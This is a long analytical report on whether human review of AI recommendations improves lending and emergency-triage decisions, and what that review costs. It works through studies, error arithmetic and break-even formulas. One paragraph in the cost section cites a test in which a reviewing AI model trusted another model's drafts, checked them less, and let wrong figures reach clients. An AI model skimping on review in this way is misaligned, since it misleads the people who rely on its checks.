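The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how many plus or minus signs each applicant had received for gender and nationality. These professionals were still as likely to follow their AI as those who had the fair AI.

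Neither group followed the AI very closely. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always agreeing with it. A biased model still affected their choices, since even a weak influence can bias results if it consistently pushes in the same direction. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians.

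The fair AI did not remove bias over nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality, and this preference affected choices just as much with either AI as without one. Reviewers can therefore bring a protected characteristic back into lending decisions after a lender has removed it from its model. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

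The experiment is better evidence about how professionals respond to biased advice than about how much discrimination occurs in lending. Returning money in a game is unlike repaying a mortgage, and a loan officer normally judges one applicant at a time, with much more information and a compliance department. The gender result from the microloan company suggests that richer information can help. However, the professionals in the experiment had been warned of bias, while a bank's staff may not know that their model is biased. A bank should therefore compare approval rates and loan terms across groups both before and after review, regardless of what regulators have found in its sector.

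### When a loan reviewer adds value

Reviewers help most when they can find information the model lacks, such as that a family will cover a missed payment, that a lawsuit is about to end, or that a supplier has dealt with an obscure customer for years. Reviewers who only reweigh the model's data tend to make its decisions worse.

This affects which cases a lender should refer. Some applicants in a referral band have nothing to explain. An applicant with a long, complete credit history and a 9.5% probability of default may be near the cutoff simply because the risk is near it. An analyst who spends 12 minutes on the same file will probably not improve on the model. The parent on leave is a much better candidate for review, because one call to an employer can change the assessment of her risk. Lenders could refer people like her even when their scores fall well outside the band, and leave more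 of the routine close cases to the model, if the law allows it.

Working conditions can easily cancel the benefit of human review. At the Chinese lender, sharing a home province with the borrower was associated with a loss almost five times the officers' average gain, and falling behind on approvals was associated with a loss more than three times that gain. These problems are cheaper to fix than a credit model. The company could assign borrowers to officers from other provinces and take down the screen.

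It is uncertain whether review earns more than it costs on average, and most lenders would struggle to find out from their own results. The clearest test would be to let the model alone decide a random half of the referred applications, then compare the profits of the two halves. If profits varied from loan to loan with a standard deviation of 6.2% of the sum lent, as the officers' contributions did in China, the lender would need about 15,000 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.2%. Each group would be slightly larger than the total number of loans the Chinese company approved in 2024.

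## Does human review improve triage decisions?

Nurses who see an AI's suggested acuity level seem to recognise more critically ill patients than nurses who don't. That is a good reason to give nurses the AI, but it doesn't show whether their review improves on the AI's decisions alone.

Suppose that, of every 100 patients who turn out to need intensive care, nurses working alone assign a high acuity level to 79, the AI alone to 85, and nurses who see the AI's suggestion to 83. These invented figures support three different conclusions.

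| Comparison | Patients recognised | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against nurses alone | 85 against 79 | The AI is better at this task |
| Nurses with AI against nurses alone | 83 against 79 | Giving nurses the AI helps |
| Nurses with AI against AI alone | 83 against 85 | The nurses' review loses two patients |

Only the comparison between nurses using AI and AI alone measures the effect of human review. A full comparison would also count over-triage, because putting everyone in level 1 would recognise all 100 patients.

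Very few triage studies compare AI recommendations reviewed by a person with AI recommendations alone. A study by Taylor and colleagues and another at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York come close, but neither randomly assigned patients to the two approaches. Hong and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and describe the effect of these tools on clinical outcomes as poorly defined. Statistical methods for the comparison already exist. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing people with AI, people alone and AI alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to a judge's decisions about releasing defendants before trial.

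Hospitals may be unwilling to let software triage patients by itself, but they can still log the AI's suggestion for every patient and later compare it with the level the nurse chose.

### Nurses who see a suggested level

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) evaluated the tool that Levin and colleagues describe. The study covers 176,648 patients and compares the six months before and after each of the three departments introduced the tool. According to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a reprint of a ZDNET article, nurses recorded whether they agreed with the suggested level and then assigned one themselves.

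Among patients who needed critical care, the share given a high acuity level rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. That put 43 more of every 1,000 such patients near the front of the queue and reduced the number missed by about a fifth, from 212 to 169.

The nurses recognised more of the sickest patients while rating a smaller share of visits as urgent, which suggests that they were sorting patients better. The counts that Levin and colleagues give imply that the urgent ratings, levels 1 and 2, fell from 27.3% of visits to 24.9%, while levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%.

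The tool may not explain all of the improvement. The six months before its introduction and the six months after fall in different seasons, and the departments introduced it between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital. The number of visits also rose by 9.6%. If critically ill patients in the later period had more obvious symptoms, nurses would have recognised more of them without the tool. The departments started at different times, which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation. It is also unclear from the study whether earlier recognition improved patients' outcomes.

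### Nurses who agreed with the AI more often

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the AI. Nurses who agreed more often generally did better than the AI alone, while those who agreed less often did worse than the AI on every measure. A manager might conclude that the hospital should press its nurses to agree more often.

Good nurses will agree with a good tool more often even if they never look at it, so a link between agreement and better results doesn't show that the tool helped. Suppose there are only two acuity levels, the tool is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the nurses' mistakes. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will match the tool in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.1 × 0.2 when both are wrong), while a nurse who is right 60% of the time will match it in 56%. The first nurse has higher agreement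 and better results, even though the tool influenced neither nurse. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses with high agreement may have had greater clinical skill to begin with.

The same pattern can arise because nurses see different patients. A nurse who mostly sees sprained ankles will agree with the tool more often and make fewer mistakes than one who mostly sees elderly people with vague symptoms.

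The result is still the best available evidence on what review adds, because it compares the nurses' decisions with the AI's. A nurse who always agreed with the AI would get the same score as the AI. Nurses with high agreement must therefore have beaten it through their overrides, which corrected more errors than they introduced. The overrides of nurses with low agreement introduced more errors than they corrected. So review probably improved triage for some nurses and worsened it for others. Requiring the better nurses to agree every time would have removed their advantage over the AI.

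To find its best reviewers, a hospital has to look at their overrides. If a nurse overrides the tool 50 times and experts side with her in 35 of those cases, her overrides are improving triage decisions overall. Agreement rates alone aren't enough, because a nurse who clicks "agree" without thinking also has a high rate.

### A nurse's prediction added to a model

In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared triage nurses' predictions with those of a model trained on earlier visits. In September and October 2024, 574 nurses at Mount Sinai's six emergency departments answered yes or no to whether each adult patient would be admitted. The comparison covered 46,912 visits.

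| Measure | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Admitted patients correctly predicted | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| "Admit" predictions that proved right | 52.2% | 60.6% |

The nurses' accuracy overstates how well they predicted admissions. The published figures imply that hospitals admitted about 19.6% of these patients, so predicting "no admission" for every patient would have been right in 80.4% of cases. The share of admitted patients correctly predicted is more informative. The model's lead of six percentage points on that measure amounts to about 550 of the roughly 9,200 admitted patients.

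The model in the table predicted admission when it estimated the probability at 30% or more. With a 50% threshold, its accuracy was 86.7%. When the researchers combined that version with the nurses' answers, accuracy was 86.2%, slightly lower than for the model alone.

The test was quite different from human review, so this result does not show that review fails. No nurse saw the model's prediction and decided whether to change it. The researchers combined the nurse and model answers afterwards, predicting admission when more than half the votes favoured it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, admission required both votes, so the nurse could cancel an admission the model had predicted but could not add one it had missed.

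The model also used much of the nurses' judgment. Its inputs included the acuity level the nurse assigned and the notes she typed, and the acuity level was among its three strongest single predictors. The study therefore shows that a nurse's yes or no adds nothing to a model that already uses her other observations, which a hospital would lose if it removed the nurse.

Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues that suggests a better way to combine nurses' judgment with a tool's predictions. In that study, nurses predicted admission less accurately than a simple scoring tool overall, but more accurately when they felt confident. Cameron and colleagues proposed using the tool by default and letting nurses overrule it when they were certain. The Mount Sinai nurses could answer only yes or no, so their data can't be used to test this idea.

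Predicting admission is also a different task from assigning urgency. The patient with dangerously low blood sugar described earlier belongs in level 1 but may go home within hours. An elderly man with a slowly worsening leg infection may need a hospital bed but can safely wait an hour for a doctor. Mount Sinai hospitals admitted only 64.8% of level 1 patients and 38.6% of level 2 patients. Some admissions depend on whether anyone at home can look after the patient, which doesn't affect how soon the patient needs to see a doctor.

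A model can be very useful for planning beds without being safe for ordering the queue, because mistakes in the two tasks also have different consequences. Mount Sinai wants early predictions so that it can prepare beds sooner. If the model wrongly predicts an admission, a bed may stay empty for a while, whereas under-triage can leave someone with internal bleeding in the waiting room.

### An implausibly good result from Istanbul

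*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) covers 18,000 adults who came to the emergency department of a large public hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in late 2024. A computer assigned 6,000 patients to each of three triage methods: Infermedica (a commercial AI tool), the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) and the Manchester scale. The paper reports that the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI than with the Manchester scale (odds ratio 0.39).

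The hospital randomised the triage method but not human review, since nurses carried out the triage in all three groups. Infermedica recommended a category, and the hospital told nurses to use their assigned system and follow its protocol strictly. Boğa doesn't report how often nurses departed from the recommendation, or whether they could. Boğa recommends that hospitals let clinicians override such tools, but reports no results on overrides. Even if every figure were sound, the trial would show only that nurses using this AI did better than nurses using two other scales.

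The mortality result is very hard to believe. Boğa gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.47 for the odds ratio, and its width depends mainly on the number of deaths. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

(ln 0.47 − ln 0.32) / 3.92 ≈ 0.098.

The square of the log odds ratio's standard error, about 0.0096, should roughly equal 1/*a* + 1/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of deaths in the two groups. With an odds ratio of 0.39 and 6,000 patients in each group, that gives about 150 deaths with the AI and 375 with the Manchester scale. The same method gives about 240 deaths with the ESI. That would mean about 765 deaths in the department in 23 days, or 33 a day, among only a quarter of the hospital's visits. Boğa had also excluded patients with unstable vital signs and those who needed immediate lifesaving treatment.

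| | AI tool | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the "poor" risk group | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Patients with complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Deaths implied by the odds ratios | About 150 | About 240 | About 375 |
| Range of satisfaction scores | 8 to 10 | 7 to 9 | 6 to 8 |

Shorter waits can't plausibly explain the gap in death rates. The implied rates are 2.5% in the AI group and 6.3% in the Manchester group, a difference of 3.8 percentage points, but patients in the AI group saw a doctor only 20 minutes sooner on average. By the estimates cited earlier, even a tear in the aorta near the heart adds at most 2 percentage points of mortality per hour, or about 0.7 points in 20 minutes. The difference here, among ordinary stable patients, is more than five times as large.

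The groups may not have been comparable. Boğa classed patients as good, moderate or poor risk by their condition on arrival, using the same definitions for all three triage methods. Random allocation should produce nearly equal shares of each class across the three methods, but the Manchester group had twice as many "poor" patients as the others. Either it received sicker patients, or the triage method influenced the classification. In the second case, the statistical adjustment for initial condition is also unreliable.

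Other figures also need explaining. Two doctors reviewed 300 charts from each group for triage errors, but the paper tabulates the errors as if they had reviewed all 6,000. An error rate of 0.93% in 300 charts would be 2.8 charts, which is not a whole number. Real surveys also rarely produce satisfaction scores like the paper's, which average exactly 9, 8 and 7 and have standard deviations of 0.81 or 0.82, as if patients in each group had used just three scores equally often.

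Boğa describes the study as both randomised and observational, and warns against drawing causal conclusions. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended. A hospital should give the mortality figure no weight unless someone publishes the underlying data or reproduces the result.

### How often the tools get urgency wrong

Reviewers would have little to correct if AI tools made few mistakes, but two systematic reviews from October 2026 show that the tools' error rates are uncertain.

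*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* searched for studies of real patients and found only four. The tools in all four followed fixed rules or decision trees and gave advice directly to patients. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 29%, a wider range in percentage points than the under-triage rates given earlier. The review found no machine learning or generative AI system that met its criteria, so its figures are weak evidence about newer tools.

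One of the four studies compared a Finnish symptom checker with nurses' assessments of 877 patients and rated 97.6% of the tool's advice as safe. However, the tool matched the nurse in only 53.7% of cases and rated 17.2% of patients as less urgent than the nurse did. Most of these lower ratings still counted as safe because the researchers classified only the largest gaps as unsafe. None of the four studies directly measured harm to patients.

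*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of emergency care models that predict critical illness or deterioration. The average area under the curve was 0.874, which means the model gives a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't about 87% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many patients the model would miss, which depends on where the hospital sets the threshold for high acuity.

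Ashour and colleagues ran scenarios for 10,000 emergency visits, in which AI would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients than conventional triage but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. These figures are projections from assumptions, not hospital observations. If the two ranges rise together, each additional critically ill patient caught comes with three to four more false alarms.

Given this trade-off, a nurse could help by reviewing the alarms. Her review would clearly be worthwhile if she could cancel 60 of the 120 false alarms while missing only two or three of the 38 additional patients. But if she cancelled alarms more or less at random, removing half of the false ones would also remove about 19 of the 38 patients. Ashour and colleagues' scenarios contain no review step, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

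### Who decides the right answer

Comparisons of AI with staff also depend on whose judgment the researchers treat as correct. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) used a physician's rating as the standard and counted every disagreement with it as an error, so the study could not detect physicians' mistakes. Nurses matched the physician's rating for 53.1% of about 1,500 children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The gap of 29 percentage points between the two chatbots is a reason to avoid general claims about AI in triage.

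*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* gave GPT-5.2 and two experienced emergency nurses the same 50 written cases, which used computer-generated conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference triage levels, the model scored 0.90 and the nurses 0.83 and 0.84. But the nurses could not look at the patient, which is normally one of their main advantages.

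Review matters most when the AI and the physician disagree. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared their ratings at a hospital in Riyadh, where ChatGPT gave the same acuity level as the emergency physician for 85.6% of patients. A senior consultant who didn't know either rating reviewed 21 cases in which the ratings differed. The paper reports that the consultant agreed with the physician in about 64% of these cases and with ChatGPT in about 43%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because they add up to more than 100% and the consultant could agree with only one of the two in each case.

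High overall agreement is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust the AI when it disagrees with a doctor. The physician may have been right more often in disputed cases, but this is uncertain because the figures are inconsistent and the cases few. The consultant rated only the disputed cases, so any mistakes that ChatGPT and the physician shared went unnoticed. The same physician would probably also have missed them when reviewing ChatGPT's recommendations.

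### Harm scores in Hong Kong

Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, used patients' later outcomes as well as expert opinion. They gave DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, the nurses' original triage notes from 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital in 2023. One version worked from the notes and the basic definitions of the triage categories. The other also retrieved passages from the local triage guidelines and similar cases from a database of 3,000 visits to the same hospital in 2024.

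The researchers had outcomes for 226 patients and gave penalty points for harmful errors. They gave five points for sending a patient with a life-threatening condition to the non-urgent queue, two for sending a patient who needed substantial treatment or admission to that queue, and one for rating a low-risk patient as urgent. Neither the nurses nor the models made a five-point error.

| Who assigned the level | Patients needing substantial care rated non-urgent | Low-risk patients rated urgent | Points | Points per 100 patients |
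|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 13 | 18 | 44 | 19.5 |
| Model without retrieval | 8 | 30 | 46 | 20.3 |
| Model with retrieval | 6 | 19 | 31 | 13.7 |

The nurses and the plain model had almost the same harm score, but the model missed fewer patients and raised many more false alarms. Their ranking depends on how these errors are weighted. If a missed patient counted for 2.5 points instead of two, the plain model would score better than the nurses. A hospital should therefore look at the two kinds of error separately before it relies on a single harm score.

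The version with retrieval missed fewer patients than the nurses and raised about as many false alarms. The model was scored as less harmful than the nurse for 14 patients and more harmful for eight, and the scores were the same for the other 204. Because only 22 patients had different scores, the difference in harm could easily be chance (*P* = 0.29).

Those 22 cases indicate what review might achieve, although Wong and Wong did not test it. If a nurse could see the model's level as well as her own first judgment, and always knew which to choose, she would avoid the harm in the eight cases where the model did worse. That would remove at least eight of the model's 31 points. If she always kept her first judgment, the total would return to 44. The potential gain from review is smaller than the potential loss, and it depends on the nurse knowing when the model is wrong.

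### What review adds as models improve

The Hong Kong result is part of a trend. In April 2026, *Science* published a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, against doctors. One part of the study used 76 real emergency cases, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*. The researchers graded diagnostic accuracy at three points between triage and hospital admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

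At triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases, according to Hoodline's *Boston's New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026). Two physicians did so in roughly 55% and 50% of cases. The gap narrowed as more information entered the patient's chart. With 76 cases, the margin of error on the model's figure is about 11 percentage points either way.

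Diagnosing a patient and judging urgency are different tasks. A nurse can see that a grey, sweating man belongs in level 2 without knowing whether the cause is his heart or his aorta. The model and the physicians also worked separately from written records, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a doctor reviewed the model's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, though, doctors who worked with an AI did no better on written cases than the AI alone.

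As models improve, reviewers need to be more selective. Let *e* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct recommendations that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*).

A reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors therefore does more harm than good if she overrides more than the following share of its correct recommendations.

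| AI recommendations that are wrong | Most she can spoil |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

Even a fairly careless reviewer will improve triage if the AI is wrong in a fifth of cases. But if the AI is wrong in only one case in 100, a reviewer who catches half of its mistakes will still make triage worse if she also changes one in 100 of its correct recommendations to a wrong one.

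This calculation treats all errors alike, but some triage errors are more serious than others. On the Hong Kong weights, correcting a dangerous under-triage removes two error points and a needless upgrade adds one. Moving a patient from the non-urgent queue to the urgent one is therefore worthwhile if the nurse is right more than a third of the time, but the reverse move requires her to be right more than two-thirds of the time. If the patient's life might be at risk, being right once in six upgrades is enough. A hospital could reasonably let nurses raise the AI's triage level on suspicion and ask for a specific reason when they lower it. It would still need to monitor the number of upgrades, because too many would fill the urgent queue.

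The case for review is strongest where the nurse has information that the AI lacks. A better model will make fewer errors with the pulse and blood pressure it receives, but it can't account for a patient being too breathless to finish a sentence unless someone enters that. This advantage may also shrink, since Hong and colleagues found that systems combining text, vital signs and images already perform well in several settings.

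### How reviewers change with months of use

A nurse may examine every suggestion when she first uses an AI tool, but after six months without an obvious mistake, she may only glance at the suggested triage level and accept it. Another nurse, tired of false alarms, may have stopped reading the suggestions. A third may have learned that the tool is good with chest pain and poor with confused elderly patients, and override it accordingly. Wang and Baiocchi call these three patterns automation bias, alert fatigue and calibrated reliance.

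Most trials ignore such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They propose measuring four effects at any given time:

- The immediate effect compares a first use of the tool with never having had it.
- The habituation effect compares someone who has used the tool all along with someone using it for the first time.
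- The global effect compares having the tool all along with never having it, so it equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect compares someone who has just lost the tool with someone who never had it.

Here is an invented example, using the number of critically ill patients in every 100 to whom nurses give a high acuity level.

| Nurse's experience | Tool available today | Patients recognised |
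|---|---|---|
| Never used the tool | No | 79 |
| Never used the tool | Yes | 85 |
| Six months of use | Yes | 82 |
| Six months of use | No | 75 |

The immediate effect is a gain of six patients, but habituation reduces this by three, leaving a global gain of three. A one-week trial would therefore show twice the lasting benefit. The skilling effect is a loss of four patients because nurses have become worse at triage without the tool, so if the system fails one night, the department will do worse than if it had never bought it.

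Habituation reduces the value of review. Suppose the AI alone would identify 80 of these patients, and the nurse's review adds five at first but only two after six months. The AI hasn't changed, so the whole decline comes from how she reviews its suggestions. If she ends up accepting every suggestion, her review adds nothing, even if she has formal authority to overrule the AI.

Trial design can hide this. Some trials randomize by patient, so the same nurse sees some patients with the tool and some without, and her experience with the tool can affect how she treats both groups. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results under all three patterns. The Istanbul study had a similar problem, because the hospital trained its nurses in all three triage methods within a few weeks.

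Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising the staff. Some nurses would have the tool throughout, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. Comparing a nurse in her first week with the tool to one in her sixth month, on the same date, separates habituation from seasonal changes in the patients. The estimates would be less precise than if patients were randomised, because a department has far fewer nurses than patients. The method also assumes that the AI stays the same, which may be unrealistic if the supplier keeps updating it.

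The study by Taylor and colleagues ran for six months after each department adopted the tool, which is long enough for habits to form. But the overall rise from 78.8% to 83.1% could come from a steady improvement or from a large early gain that was already fading. Monthly results would help distinguish the two.

A hospital can check whether its nurses' overrides still help by collecting cases in which the nurse and the AI chose different levels and asking experts which level was right, without telling them who chose which. If experts side with the nurse 60% of the time, about 200 cases give an 80% chance of showing that the overrides are better than a coin toss. An average Mount Sinai department sees roughly 230 patients a day, so if nurses override 5% of suggestions, it would have enough cases in less than three weeks. Repeating the check every few months would show whether the overrides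 are getting better or worse.

However, the experts would be judging from the chart. If the nurse raised a patient's level because he looked grey and could not sit still, but wrote down only his pulse, the experts might wrongly side with the AI.

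## What human review costs

Reviewers' pay is the most visible cost of human review, but it may not be the largest. Lenders and hospitals also pay for training and record-keeping. Review makes applicants and patients wait longer, and reviewers replace some correct recommendations with wrong decisions. Managers can easily overlook these delays and errors because they rarely appear in a budget.

### Minutes and pay

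Researchers have timed triage more often than loan review. *The cost of diagnostic uncertainty* reports that nurses in an NHS emergency department took an average of 4.5 minutes to triage a child with a fever. The trade magazine EP Monthly gives an older average of four minutes, and two minutes for the best performer. Nurses at one American hospital earned an average of $35 an hour in 2018. At that rate, a four-minute assessment costs about $2.30.

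A hospital pays most of that with or without AI, because someone has to examine the patient. Reviewing the AI's suggestion takes only the extra seconds the nurse spends considering it, but these add up. In *Time Cost of Standardized Nursing Screens in the Emergency Department*, Migdal, Harper and colleagues timed nurses at the same American hospital asking five routine questions about vaccinations, allergies and travel, which took about 25 seconds in total. Over 83,860 visits a year, the researchers estimated that the questions took 591 hours of nursing time and cost $20,675.

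That estimate is probably too high because it includes every question for every patient, but nurses asked only 36.5% of patients about travel. Adjusting for how often nurses asked each question lowers it to about 426 hours and $14,900. If nurses spent 30 seconds considering an AI suggestion for each patient, the department would use about 700 hours a year, worth $24,500.

Independent timings of loan reviews are scarce. Most figures come from companies that sell software to replace the work and so have a reason to choose high ones. Instabase's *Accelerate Mortgage Decisioning and Revenue Growth While Containing Cost*, a vendor's brochure, claims that automation saves underwriters 9 to 36 minutes per mortgage application. Another vendor's article, Reggora's *How Time Actually IS Money in Your Appraisal Operation*, puts the cost of an extra 30 minutes of manual work at $99 per loan, or almost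 $200 an hour.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) uses a much lower rate of £35 for an hour of a manager's time, based on £29 in pay plus 22% for other employment costs. At that rate, the 12-minute file review in the earlier example would cost £7 and a half-hour meeting with the applicant, as at the Chinese lender, £17.50.

These sums are small compared with the cost of making a mortgage. In *Manual Verification is a Hidden Tax on Lender Profitability*, Hardesty, who also works for a vendor, cites a figure of more than $11,500 per loan from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders. Even at Reggora's rate, half an hour of review costs less than 1% of that.

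Lenders can also lose money by making review cheaper. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on American lenders that saved on wages by using remote loan officers. Working with a local officer raised the approval rate by 0.64 percentage points for house purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing, and the extra loans were no riskier than those already approved. Nationwide, that would have meant about 70,000 more purchase approvals and nearly 200,000 more refinancings in 2018 and 2019. The research compared officers' locations and did not test AI advice. The accounting problem is the same, though, because a lender can see the wages it saves every month but not the profit it would have made on the good loans it refused.

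### The European Commission's estimate

The European Commission estimated the cost of human oversight at €7,764 per system when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) breaks the figure down.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a data scientist's time for a year | €6,400 |
| Additional software | €500 |
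| 27 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, including 8 hours for training | €864 |
| Total | €7,764 |

This would pay for someone to monitor a system, but not for reviewing many individual cases. A tenth of a working year is about 170 hours, enough for 850 loan files at 12 minutes each. In an emergency department with 230 patients a day, spending half a minute per patient would use up those hours in about three months. The training allowance is also small, as eight hours covers one day for one person. Training 20 analysts for a day each would cost a bank €5,120 at the same hourly rate.

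The researchers acknowledged that they did not know what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems. Businesses told them that €32 an hour was too low, but they kept it as an EU average, reasoning that these businesses operated in richer economies. The estimate leaves out two risks that some respondents to the Commission's public consultation warned about: human oversight could do harm where speed matters, and people could make a system's output less accurate.

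The study's separate record-keeping cost of €4,390 per system covers documenting the system, not writing notes on each case. Those notes take up the reviewer's time. If each note adds two minutes, an analyst who could review 35 files a day at 12 minutes each can review only 30.

The European Commission's own quality-control body also criticised the impact assessment for not clearly justifying its cost levels or presenting their sources. The *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) nonetheless approved the revised assessment, after the board had rejected an earlier draft. The draft put the recurring cost to businesses at €5,000 to €8,000 per application.

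According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the EU's later amendments came without a comprehensive impact assessment, and their savings estimates were overly simplistic. In the UK, the ICO estimates that reading its draft guidance once would cost an organisation £111. It lists record-keeping among the continuing costs of compliance, most of which it attributes to the legislation and not to its guidance. Partly for that reason, it does not estimate the cost of human review.

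### The value of one review

The earlier test for triage, whether a reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, leaves out money. To include it, let *q* be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, *f* the share of right ones that she spoils, *L* the loss from each wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. The value of one review is then

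*L* × [*q* × *d* − (1 − *q*) × *f*] − *c*.

This example uses invented figures. A wrong decision costs the lender £2,000, and each review costs £20, which pays for about 34 minutes at £35 an hour. The reviewer corrects 40% of wrong recommendations and changes 2% of right ones to wrong ones. The results for 1,000 applications are as follows.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Corrected | Spoiled | Saved by better decisions | Cost of reviews | Value per case |
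|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | £128,000 | £20,000 | +£108 |
| 10% | 40 | 18 | £44,000 | £20,000 | +£24 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | £2,000 | £20,000 | −£18 |

When 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewer catches 20 mistakes but introduces 19 others, so the lender pays £20,000 to get one more decision right.

Setting the value to zero gives the error rate at which review breaks even:

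*q* = (*c*/*L* + *f*) / (*d* + *f*) = (0.01 + 0.02) / 0.42 ≈ 7.1%.

Cutting the cost of review has a limited effect on the break-even rate. If the review cost £7, the rate would fall to 5.6%, and even a free review would break even only if the model were wrong in 4.8% of cases. Halving the share of good recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes, from 2% to 1%, would lower the rate to 4.9%, almost as much as making the review free.

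A faster review may also catch fewer mistakes. At an error rate of 10%, a lender that halves the cost of review to £10 loses the whole saving if the share of errors corrected falls from 40% to 35%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a much larger loss in a test where one AI model checked another's drafts. When the reviewing model overrated the drafting model, it spent 21 minutes less on each draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. The test counted each such error as 600 minutes lost, so the average loss was 135 minutes per draft. A person may respond differently, because the reviewing model's instructions specified these time losses.

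A lender's reviewers may correct few errors or spoil many good recommendations. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. It recommends measuring the success rate of review, or at least stating it openly as an assumption.

The lender also needs evidence about the model's error rate before it stops reviewing. *Counting the Bandages* suggests dividing three by the highest acceptable error rate to find how many audits in a row must find no error. A limit of 7.1% requires 42 audits, and a limit of 1% requires 300. If the true error rate were 7.1%, the chance of 42 audits in a row without an error would be about 4.5%. The missing repayment outcomes described earlier make such audits harder for lenders.

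### Why the formula favours a referral band

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and its model is wrong about 5% of them. The error rate is 20% for the 1,000 applications in the referral band and about 3.3% for the other 9,000. With the same reviewer and costs as before, reviewing only the band gains the lender £108,000. Reviewing the other 9,000 as well would lose £288,000 on those applications, for a net loss of £180,000.

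The gain depends on reviewers being selective about which recommendations they overturn inside the band. If they expect mistakes there and overturn 10% of the correct recommendations, they introduce as many errors as they fix, and the lender loses the £20 it spends on each review. This is a real risk when reviewers only reweigh the data the model already used.

Using a single loss for every error can also be misleading. In the first loan example, a default cost nine times as much as a missed good loan, so the lender should calculate the value of review separately for recommended approvals and recommended refusals, using the loss for each kind of mistake.

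Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from READY of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. Reaching a reliability target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. On 10,000 cases, that is a difference of 960 reviews, or £19,200 at £20 each. A bank choosing between two models should therefore compare how many cases it would have to refer with each, as well as their accuracy.

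Reviewers may also save time if the system points them to a specific suspected error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in an American food assistance programme. In the simulation, ordinary checks chosen by risk alone cost a median of 8.0 times as much as a combination of AI flags and ordinary checks when each flag took 2.5 minutes to examine, and 4.2 times as much when it took 10 minutes. However, a loan officer who looked only at the flag could miss every error the AI had missed.

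### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures the lender's profit, which is a poor guide to applicants' rights. If the law entitles someone to human involvement, a lender can't refuse it just because the review would lose £18. The lender could add fines for breaking the law to the loss from a wrong decision, but the applicant would have the right even if nobody enforced it.

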